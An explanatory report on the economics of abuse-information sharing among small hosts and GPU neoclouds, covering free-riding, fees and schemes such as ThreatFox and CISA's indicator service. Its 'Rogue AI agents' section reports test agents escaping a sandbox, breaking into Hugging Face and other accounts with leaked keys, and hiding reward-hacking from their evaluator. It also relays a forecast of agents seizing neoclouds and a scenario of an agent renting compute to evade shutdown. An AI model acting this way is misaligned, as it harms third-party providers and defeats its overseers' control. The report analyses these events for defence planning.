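# Why small hosts and neoclouds join or avoid schemes for sharing abuse information

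## Small hosts, neoclouds and the schemes they are asked to join

Cloud and hosting companies rent out computers, and some customers use them to send spam, attack other networks or run things they have no right to run. A provider that catches such a customer can close the account, but the customer can then open a new one at another company that does not know about the misuse. This move from a provider that checks to one that does not is called displacement, and abuse-sharing schemes exist largely to prevent it. Their members share information about misuse so that the second company has a chance of recognising the customer.

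A scheme for sharing abuse information works only among its members. Large firms start most of these schemes, and many small hosts and companies that rent out AI chips don't join. Their absence has drawn more attention since 2026, when AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) began appearing on other companies' machines without permission.

### The market

According to Computer Weekly's *Do neoclouds mean a world where anything is possible?*, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle hold almost two-thirds of the cloud market. The largest of these general clouds are called hyperscalers. Among other services, they sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is raw computing, storage or networking on which customers run their own software.

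Small hosts, at the other end, rent out servers or web space with a handful of staff. The person who reads the complaints may also replace the disks. Resellers rent machines from one provider and rent them on to their own customers, so the original provider sees a single client even when there are hundreds of users. GPU marketplaces match people who own spare graphics chips, the processors on which most AI runs, with people who want to rent them by the hour. Because the marketplace has the payment records and the owner has the machine, neither alone may know enough to spot misuse.

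Neoclouds are cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Computer Weekly reports that many grew out of cryptocurrency mining and that chip suppliers have funded part of their growth. Some run their own data centres, and others put their chips in rented halls. Their first customers were developers of large AI models, and hyperscalers are also major buyers. Their selling point is speed. A hyperscaler takes years to decide on a new cluster of GPUs, while a neocloud can be ready in six months or less because only a few people need to agree on the deal.

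Neoclouds vary so much in size that the label is a poor guide to which firms will join a scheme. CoreWeave took in $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and had a backlog of $104.2 billion in contracted revenue, according to Asianet Newsable. Nebius took in $582.3 million in the same quarter. The AI cloud business of IREN, a former bitcoin miner, took in $128.8 million in its whole fiscal year, about a twentieth of what CoreWeave took in over three months. Yet IREN is a listed company, far larger than a start-up with a few racks of chips.

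Size changes a neocloud's incentives to join. A large neocloud's typical early customer negotiated to reserve thousands of GPUs for a single job lasting weeks, so the company knew its customers well. It can also spread the cost of a security team over billions in revenue, and it has long contracts to lose if something goes badly wrong. A small neocloud that fills its spare capacity with strangers who sign up online has more unknown customers per employee and less money to spend on checking them. This distinction is not fixed, because Nebius and the smaller NexGen Cloud are building something closer to a general cloud, which should bring them more customers, and less familiar ones, than a few giant contracts would.

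### One case, from detection to suspension

In a hypothetical case, a mid-sized cloud company sees a new account start forty servers within an hour and begin probing thousands of outside addresses. The same afternoon, outsiders send the company abuse reports, which are notices that something on its network is causing harm. An analyst reads the logs, finds that the customer paid with a stolen card, and suspends the account.

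That would settle the matter for the company, but sharing through the scheme takes further work. The analyst picks out indicators, which are pieces of data that another provider could recognise: the internet address from which the customer logged in, a hash (a short code that identifies a file) of the software on the servers, and a fingerprint of the payment card. Two companies can use the fingerprint to match a card without showing each other its number, provided that both compute the fingerprint in the same way. The analyst then removes what could identify bystanders, adds the time and a confidence level, and sends the package to the other members.

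One of them is a small host. It can compare the indicators with its own accounts within minutes if its systems read the scheme's feed automatically, but the check may take days if the feed goes to a shared mailbox. It finds an account opened two hours earlier with the same card. The match is only a reason to investigate, because the card may have been stolen from an innocent customer and hundreds of people can share one internet address. The host checks the account, sees the same probing, suspends it and tells the scheme that the indicator was accurate.

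| Step | What it asks of a member |
|---|---|
| Detect | Logs that go back far enough, some monitoring, and a person who reads abuse reports |
| Make the indicator | An analyst's judgement, a common data format, removal of personal details |
| Share | A legal basis for disclosure, a signed agreement, trust in the other members |
| Check | Customer records good enough to match against, and software to do the matching |
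| Act | Time to investigate, terms of service that allow suspension, readiness to give up the revenue |
| Report back | A few more minutes of the same analyst's day |

Hardly any of this grows in proportion to the number of servers a company owns, so a host with five employees needs most of the same items as one with five thousand.

The legal basis for sharing has also been unsteady in the United States. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability and antitrust claims when they exchange threat information. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress extended it for only a year, according to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*. In early September 2026, the law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, advised clients to consult lawyers about other protections, such as contract terms, in case the act expired again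 at the end of that month. A small host has to pay for this advice because, unlike a hyperscaler, it has no staff to draft such terms.

### Who founds the schemes

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. Its member firms signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers: flaws in frontier AI models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards; threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to the models or manipulate them; and worrying capabilities, such as the ability to help make biological weapons and "model autonomy". Three of the members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are hyperscalers, but they take part mainly as developers of AI. None of the six companies is a small host or a neocloud.

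Hosts are not next in line to join, either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have shared material such as collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), and describes a planned pilot with outsiders "starting with other frontier AI companies". The definition of a threat can include indicators and possible attackers, so some of what the members hold would interest a host. But the agreement is meant to protect models, so a host that finds an odd customer on its servers and doesn't know which model is involved has little to share under it.

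Telephone and cable companies founded the second body, C2 ISAC. An ISAC, or information sharing and analysis centre, lets companies in one industry exchange warnings. T-Mobile's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) announced the new centre in May 2026. AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo created it, and their chief information security officers make up the first board. The founders said that no company can see every threat by itself, which is just as true of hosting. All eight are communications companies, though, and the announcement gives no terms on which a smaller firm could join. C2 ISAC presents itself as building on the work of an older centre, dating from 1984, that brings government agencies together with private communications and IT companies.

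The third scheme is a government clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity, which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. An executive order of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register (2026), told the Treasury to set it up, and the White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. Outsiders cannot check whether any small hosts have joined. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported for CNN that officials declined to name the companies and described them only as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies. Reuters, in *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, likewise got no names of the AI developers involved. The executive order also offers security tools to small organisations, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

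Gold Eagle also handles a different kind of information, reports of software flaws. It checks the reports, removes duplicates and helps distribute the fixes. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* points out that a company under attack still has to use other channels. A small host benefits from the fixes whether or not it takes part, but Gold Eagle gives it no information about new customers.

The known members of the three bodies include no small hosts or neoclouds, and none of the bodies was built mainly to share information about people who rent servers. Founders shape a scheme around the problems they already have, which in these cases were the safety of AI models, telephone networks and widely used software.

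### Rogue AI agents

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts outside the control of those responsible for it. The best-documented case dates from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off and in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out, guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into part of its production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face described the intrusion on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not yet know whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that the agents were its own.

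For other providers, the agents' use of companies that were not their target matters more. The agents found passwords and keys that people had left exposed online, and used them to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage. In its later technical report, OpenAI also describes how an agent took over a customer's container, a sealed-off space for running software, on the cloud platform Modal and worked from there. Modal said its platform itself was not compromised.

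The same report includes an unplanned example of what sharing can do. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored in one of the outside accounts, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the same account in its own investigation. Within a day, a few matching indicators connected the two companies' investigations of the same incident. But the match came a week after the intrusion ended, and it happened because one company contacted the other directly, without a standing channel. The owner of a small service in the middle would have had no reason to make contact.

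Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, drew a more alarming conclusion. "Neoclouds have limited cybersecurity," he wrote on X, according to Asianet Newsable. He predicted that the next agents to go rogue would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. He is well placed to make this forecast, but he gave no measurements with it. CoreWeave and Nebius both point to security controls they already have, but Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, count Lightning AI, which sells computing to AI developers, among the companies breached in the weeks before November 30.

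The usual reply to such fears is that suitable hardware is scarce. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that today's best models need massive data centres and that few places could host them. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* he adds that agents would need human help to get much more computing. These limits make a takeover of the whole internet less likely, but they do little to reassure neoclouds, because if few companies own suitable chips, an agent looking for them has few places to try. Ordinary small hosts also remain exposed to the other use seen in July, since relaying traffic and storing files take no GPUs.

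Some experts reject the word "rogue". Vishal Misra of Columbia University said in the same news story that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the test environment was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the episode negligence. Much of OpenAI's own account supports them. Its staff found on July 5 that agents had taken control of an internal server, but the security tests resumed on July 7, a day before agents reached the internet again. OpenAI also concedes that training had rewarded some forms of cheating. Yet it describes models trying to hide that cheating from the evaluator, which tighter security would not fix. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* takes roughly this middle position, arguing that known methods would have prevented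 the July incident but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. A host does not need to settle the argument, because the traffic reaches its servers with nobody in charge of it whether training or carelessness was the cause.

### Renting and breaking in

A scheme's options for dealing with an agent depend on how the agent gets its computing. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates the types that have happened from those that remain hypothetical. Some agents have broken out of their developer's systems and others have broken into someone else's, but full escape and the infiltration of organisations from inside are still hypothetical.

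In the Hürriyet Daily News story, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes one way an agent could escape. It rents a machine from a cloud company, and its developer can no longer switch it off. As a customer, the agent has to give an email address and a means of payment, and log in from somewhere, and all of these can become indicators. If one provider suspends it and it tries the next, the case is much like the one with the stolen card. Sharing abuse information suits this problem well, and so do know-your-customer (KYC) checks, by which a provider establishes who is renting.

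An agent that breaks in doesn't sign up for an account, so the first defences against it are patched software, well-protected passwords and strong isolation between customers. A company without these defences gains little from a list of other companies' bad accounts. Sharing still helps after a break-in, when the victim can warn others about the addresses and tools involved.

Much of what happened in July falls between the two. The agents used accounts belonging to real customers whose only fault was leaving a key exposed. Marking such a customer as an abuser would punish the wrong person, while marking the key as stolen would let every provider cancel it. Both the scheme and the small host receiving the indicator need to be able to tell an abusive customer from a stolen key.

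### The decision

A provider that is asked to join a scheme expects to gain *b* in a year from the warnings it receives, while membership costs it *c* in fees, staff time and lost business. It joins if *b* > *c*. Its membership is also worth *e* to everyone else, so providers and the public together would be better off with it in the scheme whenever *b* + *e* > *c*.

Suppose a host sees a 5 per cent chance each year that a warning will save it from a $200,000 incident, which is worth $10,000, and expects to avoid another $5,000 in card fraud. Membership would cost it $40,000, and its reports would save other companies and their customers $60,000. With these invented figures, joining would create $75,000 of value for $40,000, but the host stays out because it would be $25,000 worse off.

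Rogue agents widen this gap. When an agent uses a small host as a relay, most of the damage falls on whoever is at the other end of the connection, so *e* can be very large while *b* hardly changes. The host may know this, but it joins when its own expected gain exceeds its own cost, whatever the gain to others.

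## Why a provider can gain from sharing without contributing

A provider that joins a scheme decides separately whether to receive other companies' warnings and whether to send its own. Nearly all the benefit comes from receiving warnings, while sending them takes an analyst's time and needs a legal basis. If the scheme allows it, a provider saves money by receiving warnings without sending any, which is called free-riding.

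Abuse data are easy to free-ride on because one provider can use them without leaving less for others. A thousand hosts, for example, can check their accounts against the same file hash. Economists call such information a public good if anyone can get it, and a club good if its owners can exclude outsiders.

### Forty hosts

Suppose there are 40 hosts of equal size, and contributing to a scheme would cost each one $20,000 a year, mostly in staff time. The indicators from one host save every host, including the contributor, $3,000 a year in fraud and clean-up. Each contribution is therefore worth $120,000 a year to the group, six times its cost. But the contributor gets only $3,000 of that, so it ends the year $17,000 worse off than if it had not contributed.

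In the earlier notation, *c* is $20,000 and *e* is $117,000. The private gain *b* falls to $3,000, because a host receives the other hosts' warnings whether or not it contributes. Contributing therefore loses a host $17,000 however many others take part, so nobody contributes. If all 40 hosts contributed, each would spend $20,000 and save $120,000, leaving it $100,000 better off. Even then, any one of them could stop contributing, still save $117,000 from the other 39 hosts' warnings, and gain $17,000.

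The result changes if only contributors receive the data. With all 40 hosts taking part, a host that stops contributing loses its whole net gain of $100,000, so it stays. Starting the scheme is harder, because a lone contributor loses $17,000, and six contributors each save only $18,000 for the $20,000 they spend. Contributors come out ahead only when there are at least seven of them, so a scheme with this rule has to start with a group that commits together.

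It also doesn't bring in the smallest hosts. Suppose one of the 40 is a tenth the size of the others and has a tenth as much fraud to prevent. Each contribution saves it $300, and all 40 together save it $12,000. Its analyst's time costs as much as anyone else's, so it would spend $20,000 to save $12,000, and it stays out. Membership would cover its cost only if the host were at least a sixth the size of the others.

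Whether the small host's absence matters depends on how useful its indicators would be to the others. If they are as useful as a large host's, the other 39 members lose $117,000 a year because the small host wasn't offered a discount of a little over $8,000. If it sees a tenth as much abuse and its indicators save each member only $300, its contribution is worth less than $12,000 in total, and the group is better off without that contribution. In that case the scheme should still let the small host read the data, rather than restrict access to contributors, because access costs the members nothing and saves the host $11,700.

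Research on blacklists, which are lists of addresses and sites involved in abuse, gives some support to the more generous assumption. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017) describes a comparison of 25 common blacklists in which more than 99 per cent of the entries appeared on only one list. It also cites a study which estimated that 15 public lists of malware sites together caught less than 20 per cent of the sites they were meant to detect. With so little overlap, even a minor contributor probably knows of abuse that nobody else has recorded. That doesn't make the information worth $3,000 to each of the others, because an address on one list may never affect another host.

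### When sharing itself costs nothing

In the example, hosts withhold information because contributing is expensive. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) conclude in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* that firms can have a reason to withhold it even when sharing is free.

Their model has two firms. Each spends an amount *x* on security and suffers a loss *L* if someone breaches its systems. Each also shares a fraction *θ* of its security information, from none (0) to all of it (1), and this gives the other firm some of the benefit of its spending. The probability of a breach, *P*, falls as a firm spends more or receives more, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Firm 1 chooses its spending to minimise its expected loss plus its outlay:

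*P*(*x*₁, *θ*₂*x*₂) · *L*₁ + *x*₁

The firms care only about expected costs, not about risk as such. Gordon and colleagues also deliberately leave out rivalry by assuming that a breach at one firm does not raise the other's profits.

One formula in their paper sets the chance of a breach at 1/((*x* + 1)(*y* + 1)), where *x* is the firm's own spending and *y* is what its partner passes on, both in thousands of dollars. With an invented loss of $100,000, a firm on its own does best to spend $9,000, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of a breach and a total expected cost of $19,000. If both firms have to share everything, each cuts its spending to about $3,600, yet the chance of a breach falls below 5 per cent and each firm's total expected cost falls to about $8,300.

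The paper's general result is that compulsory sharing lowers each firm's total costs, but sharing does not always make the firms safer. In another of the paper's examples, a firm that receives information cuts its own spending so far that its chance of a breach rises slightly, though its total costs still fall. Firms that share also spend less than would be best for the pair, because neither counts the benefit to its partner when it sets its budget. With the figures above, both would be better off if each spent about 4.8.

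Sharing breaks down once the firms can choose how much to share. The table shows each firm's total expected cost, calculated with the same formula.

| | Firm B shares everything | Firm B shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A shares everything | A: $8,300; B: $8,300 | A: $19,000; B: $5,300 |
| Firm A shares nothing | A: $5,300; B: $19,000 | A: $19,000; B: $19,000 |

If A stops sharing while B continues, B has to pay for its own protection and raises its spending from about $3,600 to $9,000. Because B still shares, A benefits from that larger budget and its costs fall. B is tempted to stop sharing for the same reason. Once B does, A pays $19,000 whether or not it shares, so it has no reason to share either. Gordon and colleagues conclude that, without some further incentive, both firms will break any agreement and share nothing.

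Gordon and colleagues propose that the scheme charge each member for the losses that other members suffer, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those members would expect if everyone behaved ideally. Each firm would then treat the other members' losses as its own, and at the best outcome the expected charges and subsidies would cancel out. But the organisers would have to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affects its risk. A five-person host seems unlikely to disclose that much, or to accept a bill for a breach at another company. Gordon and colleagues also mention subsidies tied to the amount shared, subsidised insurance and regulation, and warn that a badly designed incentive could encourage breaches.

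The breakdown depends on the model's assumption that a partner's information substitutes for a firm's own spending, so that the more a firm receives, the less its next dollar achieves. This may not be true of hosts. Abuse indicators are useless to a host with poor customer records and no matching software, so receiving more of them often makes it more worthwhile to spend on both. A firm that shared more would then prompt its partner to spend more and would get some of the benefit itself, so it would have less reason to withhold information, or even a reason to share it. Gordon and colleagues dismiss this possibility as unrealistic in a footnote, which seems too hasty for abuse data. Even so, it would not solve the 40 hosts' problem, which is the $20,000.

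### Total effort and the weakest member

Both models assume that each contribution adds to the others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in other ways, and that the size of the free-riding problem depends on how they combine. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems and explained it with the defence of a city. If the city's safety depends on the strength of a single wall, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point, only the least effort counts. If there are several walls and safety depends on the highest, only the greatest effort counts.

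The results of an abuse-sharing scheme depend on providers' efforts in three ways. Spotting abuse across many networks depends on their total effort, since each host sees a different part of it. Working out how new malicious software behaves depends on the best single effort, because every provider can use one good analysis. Keeping a suspended customer off the internet depends on the weakest provider, since the customer needs only one that will accept them.

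Varian finds that when the outcome depends on the parties' total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the rest free-ride. This fits the pattern of very large firms founding the schemes, since they have the most to protect and can spread the cost of analysts over the most customers. A small host that sees a hyperscaler paying for detection has little reason to contribute.

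Hirshleifer found that free-riding tends to be a milder problem where the weakest effort decides the outcome and a worse one where the best effort does. A person responsible for one section of a sea wall can't rely on the neighbours' work, because water will come in at the neglected section and flood that person's house too. In Varian's version, each party matches the others' effort up to the level that suits the one with the least to gain, and any effort above that level is wasted. *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989) reports laboratory experiments that strongly confirmed the predictions for all three cases when participants moved in turn. When they chose at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the ideal.

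The reassuring part of this result does not carry over to suspended customers, because it requires the careless party to suffer from the failure it causes. A host that accepts a customer whom three others have suspended is the weakest point in the shared defense, but it may suffer very little itself, like the small host that a rogue agent uses as a relay.

Varian also shows that when parties differ in their costs, a larger group makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on total effort, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest member's effort. This is because a larger group is more likely to include both someone very capable and someone very careless. A scheme can't solve the second problem by admitting only careful hosts, because the careless ones stay in the market.

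The legal remedies also differ. For total effort, Varian would make the party that can prevent failure most cheaply pay for the harm to everyone else. For the weakest-member case, he recommends a negligence rule, under which a court or regulator sets a level of care and a party that falls below it pays for the resulting damage. By this reasoning, a subsidy or a charge on the best-placed firms could be enough to get abuse detected, but keeping suspended customers out requires a minimum standard for every host, including those that would never volunteer.

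### Where suspended customers go

Because of displacement, each host outside the scheme receives more suspended customers as the scheme grows. Suppose 400 suspended customers a year look for a new host among the 40 hosts, that members recognise them all and turn them away, and that they spread evenly over the hosts outside. When ten hosts have joined, each of the 30 outsiders receives about 13 of these customers. When 30 have joined, each of the ten outsiders receives 40, and when 39 have joined, the one remaining outsider receives all 400.

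Whether this encourages outsiders to join or stay out depends on whether the displaced customers make or lose them money. Suppose that, leaving those customers aside, joining costs a small host a net $6,000 a year, and that each displaced customer costs the host $150 more than it pays, in reversed card payments and staff time. Once only ten outsiders remain, they lose $6,000 each, and joining costs no more than staying out. When one more host joins, the other nine lose almost $6,700 each, so they have good reason to follow, and the scheme fills up without outside pressure.

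If each displaced customer instead earns the host a profit of $150, their movement to hosts outside the scheme discourages those hosts from joining. The ten outsiders earn an extra $6,000 each, and if only one remained outside, it would earn an extra $60,000. Each host that joins therefore makes staying out more profitable for the rest. A customer who pays with a stolen card usually causes the host a loss, since the bank takes the money back. A customer who pays with real money and harms only people elsewhere may be profitable, and some hosts seek out such customers.

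Suspended customers probably wouldn't spread evenly across the hosts outside the scheme. They are likely to look for the loosest checks, so a few outsiders would feel the effect long before the others. Some customers would give up after enough refusals, which would slow the build-up of suspended customers at outside hosts. Others would return to members with a new card and address, and the members would fail to recognise them. Customers who need GPUs have fewer companies to try, so the same number of refusals would send more customers to each neocloud outside the scheme.

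There is little direct evidence that abuse moves from providers that share information to those that don't. Fisher (2003) reported on a model by Stuart Schechter and a colleague at Harvard in which companies that share data about attacks become less attractive targets and so are less likely to be attacked. Gordon and colleagues note that the model draws on earlier research into ordinary burglary. Abusive customers may well prefer hosts that don't share, just as attackers in the model prefer companies that don't, but choosing a host is a different decision from choosing a victim. In a more concrete case, described by Jhaveri and colleagues, volunteers fighting fraudulent banking websites found that the sites came back quickly after hosts shut them down, and turned to keeping a shared database of them instead. The case shows that suspension alone often fails, but it doesn't show where the sites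 went.

Displacement can also make a scheme look more successful than it is. If the organisers measure abuse only on members' networks, the numbers will improve when abusive customers move to hosts outside the scheme. Part of the benefit *e* that members give one another then comes from shifting harm to those hosts, and the public receives the same spam from a different address.

### Who contributes to ThreatFox

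ThreatFox is a good test of the theory because it does nothing to stop free-riding. The Swiss project abuse.ch launched it in March 2021 as a free platform for sharing indicators of malicious software, and anyone can download the data without registering. *Building Collaborative Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Jollès, Gillard and colleagues, 2023) analysed its records up to July 4, 2022. By then users had published 767,396 indicators, some anonymously and the rest under 106 names.

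About 10 per cent of the users supplied around 98 per cent of the indicators. Jollès and colleagues read this as evidence of free-riding, but it is weaker than it looks because contributors differ in how much they have to offer. Someone who runs an automated system for collecting malware can post thousands of indicators, while an analyst who comes across one infected machine can post only a few. The real free-riders are the people who download the data and never post, and they don't appear in the records because they don't have to register.

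Sharing on ThreatFox is much closer to Varian's outcome, in which the few with the most to gain or the lowest costs do nearly all the work, than to the bleakest prediction, that firms left to themselves will share nothing. Total contributions grew faster than linearly throughout the period, although new contributors arrived at a slow, steady rate. This may be good enough for ThreatFox's users, who get three-quarters of a million indicators for free, but it leaves the supply dependent on very few people.

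The platform got past the start-up problem by drawing its first contributors from an existing community. Many reporters joined within five days of the launch, and Jollès and colleagues explain that these reporters were already active on older abuse.ch platforms. After that, about one new reporter joined every five days. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, runs a sharing community that also grew out of an existing group, and Jollès and colleagues found a similar pattern there. They attribute the early success to trust among people who already knew each other. In the example of the 40 hosts, such a group would supply the seven members that a contributors-only scheme needs before joining is worthwhile. Small hosts that have never worked together would have to build that group first.

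ThreatFox also lets users ask for indicators, and gives contributors credits, which can't be exchanged for anything but count towards a public ranking. Of 105 requests, 62 received at least one answer. Jollès and colleagues suggest that many of the rest failed because few people share, and because users can answer only if they already have the indicator. Of the internet domains shared in connection with Formbook, a malicious program, 80 per cent appeared while a request for them was open. The credits may have encouraged this, but Jollès and colleagues concede that an attack under way at the time could have caused both the request and the answers.

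None of this measures how a hosting company would behave. ThreatFox's named reporters go by their Twitter names, and many of them presumably collect malware for work or out of interest. Publishing an indicator about malware takes them little effort and reveals nothing about their customers. A host that reports its own customer has more work to do and more to lose, so a scheme among hosts would probably attract fewer volunteers than ThreatFox did.

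### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government has tried to overcome the problem by paying for a scheme itself. Since 2016 its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run Automated Indicator Sharing, through which federal agencies, companies and others exchange machine-readable indicators. Participants pay no fee, and CISA spends about $1 million a month running it.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) found in a 2024 audit that the programme was in steep decline. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, the inspector general attributed the loss of participants partly to the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. A follow-up report, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), extends the figures to 2024.

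| Year | All participants | Participants outside the federal government | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The volume depended on one contributor at a time. It collapsed in 2022 mainly because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million items, stopped sharing over security concerns. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one private company had joined in March. That company supplied 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of the one for federal agencies. It runs a cybersecurity platform and passes on data that its clients contribute, so sharing each further indicator probably takes it very little effort. This is the total-effort case again, in which the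 contributor that can share most easily supplies nearly everything. DHS OIG warned that the programme's growth could not last if its top contributors left.

Free-riding does not explain the fall in participants. A free-rider has good reason to stay in a scheme that is free and requires nothing in return, yet the number of participants outside the federal government fell by almost two-thirds between 2020 and 2024. Most of those who left had gone by 2021, when the programme was still distributing almost 10 million items a year, so the later collapse in volume can't have driven them away. DHS OIG faults the agency for doing too little to recruit participants. It also reports that the participants it interviewed found the service useful, but only ten of the 135 it asked for their views replied, all of them private organisations. That group would not include people who had left because the indicators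 weren't worth the trouble.

The programme's future is not yet secure. In 2025 the agency told the inspector general that it had no near-term plan to end the service, even if the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired, and promised to finish weighing the service's costs and benefits by June 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the act lapsed for a second time in 2026. After further extensions, its protections run only to December 11, 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a defence bill passed by the House would extend them to 2035 and require the government to keep some means of sharing indicators in real time. As of November, the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill.

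For a small host, the departures from a free service are more troubling than the lack of contributors. A scheme can work despite free-riders if a few large members supply enough data, as ThreatFox does. But organisations that stop even receiving indicators must either find them worth less than the staff time needed to use them or have never learned what the service could do, and waiving the fee solves neither problem.

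## What membership costs a small provider and what it returns

Membership would have cost the small host in the first example $40,000 a year and brought it $15,000. In such cases, most of the money pays for people's time and only a small part goes to dues.

### Published fees

Schemes generally charge small companies less. Irish Internet Hotline's *Membership Guide* (2025) invites a first group of hosting and cloud companies to join Ireland's national reporting service for illegal online content in 2026. The indicative fee starts at €400 a year for small and medium-sized firms and reaches €18,000 for those with more than 251 employees. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. Its *Fees* lists charges from a little over £1,000 to more than £90,000 a year, depending on a member's industry and size.

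Both organisations deal mainly with illegal content, so their data help a host find such content on its servers but are little help in learning who is renting them. For more general warnings, a host could join IT-ISAC, the information sharing centre for technology companies, where dues start at $3,000 a year. An undated IT-ISAC brochure lists the two higher tiers at $8,000 and $25,000.

Membership fees usually rise more slowly than revenue. Health-ISAC, which serves the health industry, charges $2,400 a year to members with revenue below $100 million and $10,000 to those with between $100 million and $1 billion. A firm with revenue of $2 million would pay 0.12 per cent of it, about 120 times the 0.001 per cent that a firm just under $1 billion would pay. Even so, a fee of 0.12 per cent of revenue is unlikely to decide whether the small firm joins.

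The cheaper tiers can also leave out automated feeds, which small hosts need most because members without them have to check each warning by hand. According to a 2025 benefits chart from FS-ISAC, the equivalent body for finance, the two lowest tiers include no automated feeds, and feeds cost extra in others. Schemes don't have to restrict benefits this way, since Health-ISAC gives every tier the same ones.

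Some schemes require more than money. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against spam, malware and other abuse, requires applicants to accept its bylaws and a membership agreement. Its board decides whether to admit them, partly on their potential to contribute, and reconsiders that decision every 12 months. New members normally can't mention their membership publicly for the first year, so a host that wants to advertise it to customers has to wait. M3AAWG also holds three meetings a year, each lasting three days, and registration for one in 2026 costs at least $600. At that price, a five-person company that sent one employee to all three would pay at least $1,800 plus travel and lose nine days of that employee's work.

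### Where the rest of the money goes

The amounts in this table are invented, except the dues, which match the lowest and highest tiers in IT-ISAC's brochure. The small host has 10,000 customers and the large provider has a million.

| Yearly cost | How it grows | Small host | Large provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues | In steps, more slowly than the company | $3,000 | $25,000 |
| Legal review | Mostly fixed | $6,000 | $50,000 |
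| Software to send and receive indicators | Mostly fixed | $10,000 | $150,000 |
| Routine staff time, including preparing indicators | Mostly fixed | $13,000 | $175,000 |
| Investigating matches | With the number of customers | $6,000 | $600,000 |
| Suspending honest customers by mistake | With the number of customers | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | | $40,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Cost per customer | | $4.00 | $1.20 |

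The small host pays more than three times as much per customer as the large provider. The whole difference comes from the first four rows, which cost the small host $3.20 per customer and the large provider 40 cents. Investigations and mistakes together cost each of them 80 cents per customer.

Legal review covers the membership agreement, the privacy rules on sharing customers' details, and the provider's protection if a customer sues. It has to be repeated when the law changes, and the main US law on information sharing has lapsed twice since September 2025. Identity checks like those a proposed US rule would require are a separate expense.

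A scheme can cover part of a host's software cost. IT-ISAC membership includes a platform that stores and sorts thousands of indicators a week, so a host doesn't have to buy one. Someone still has to connect the platform to the host's billing and login records, which each host keeps somewhat differently.

If the scheme waived its dues, the small host would still pay $37,000 for a benefit of $15,000, so a subsidy covering only the dues would hardly affect its decision. The host would save more by free-riding, where the scheme allows it.

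### The reports a host already gets

A scheme's warnings add to the many abuse reports a provider already receives. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, who surveyed more than 50 studies, an average-sized internet service provider or host can easily receive thousands of reports a day, on everything from hacked websites to copyright. They say the people who handle these reports face difficult trade-offs, because the abuse often doesn't harm the provider but dealing with it costs money.

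*Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) analyses records that Dutch investigators seized from a hosting company in 2020. Over nine years the company had received 1.31 million abuse reports, or about 390 a day, and fewer than five people dealt with its clients. Spending two minutes on each report would have taken 13 hours a day.

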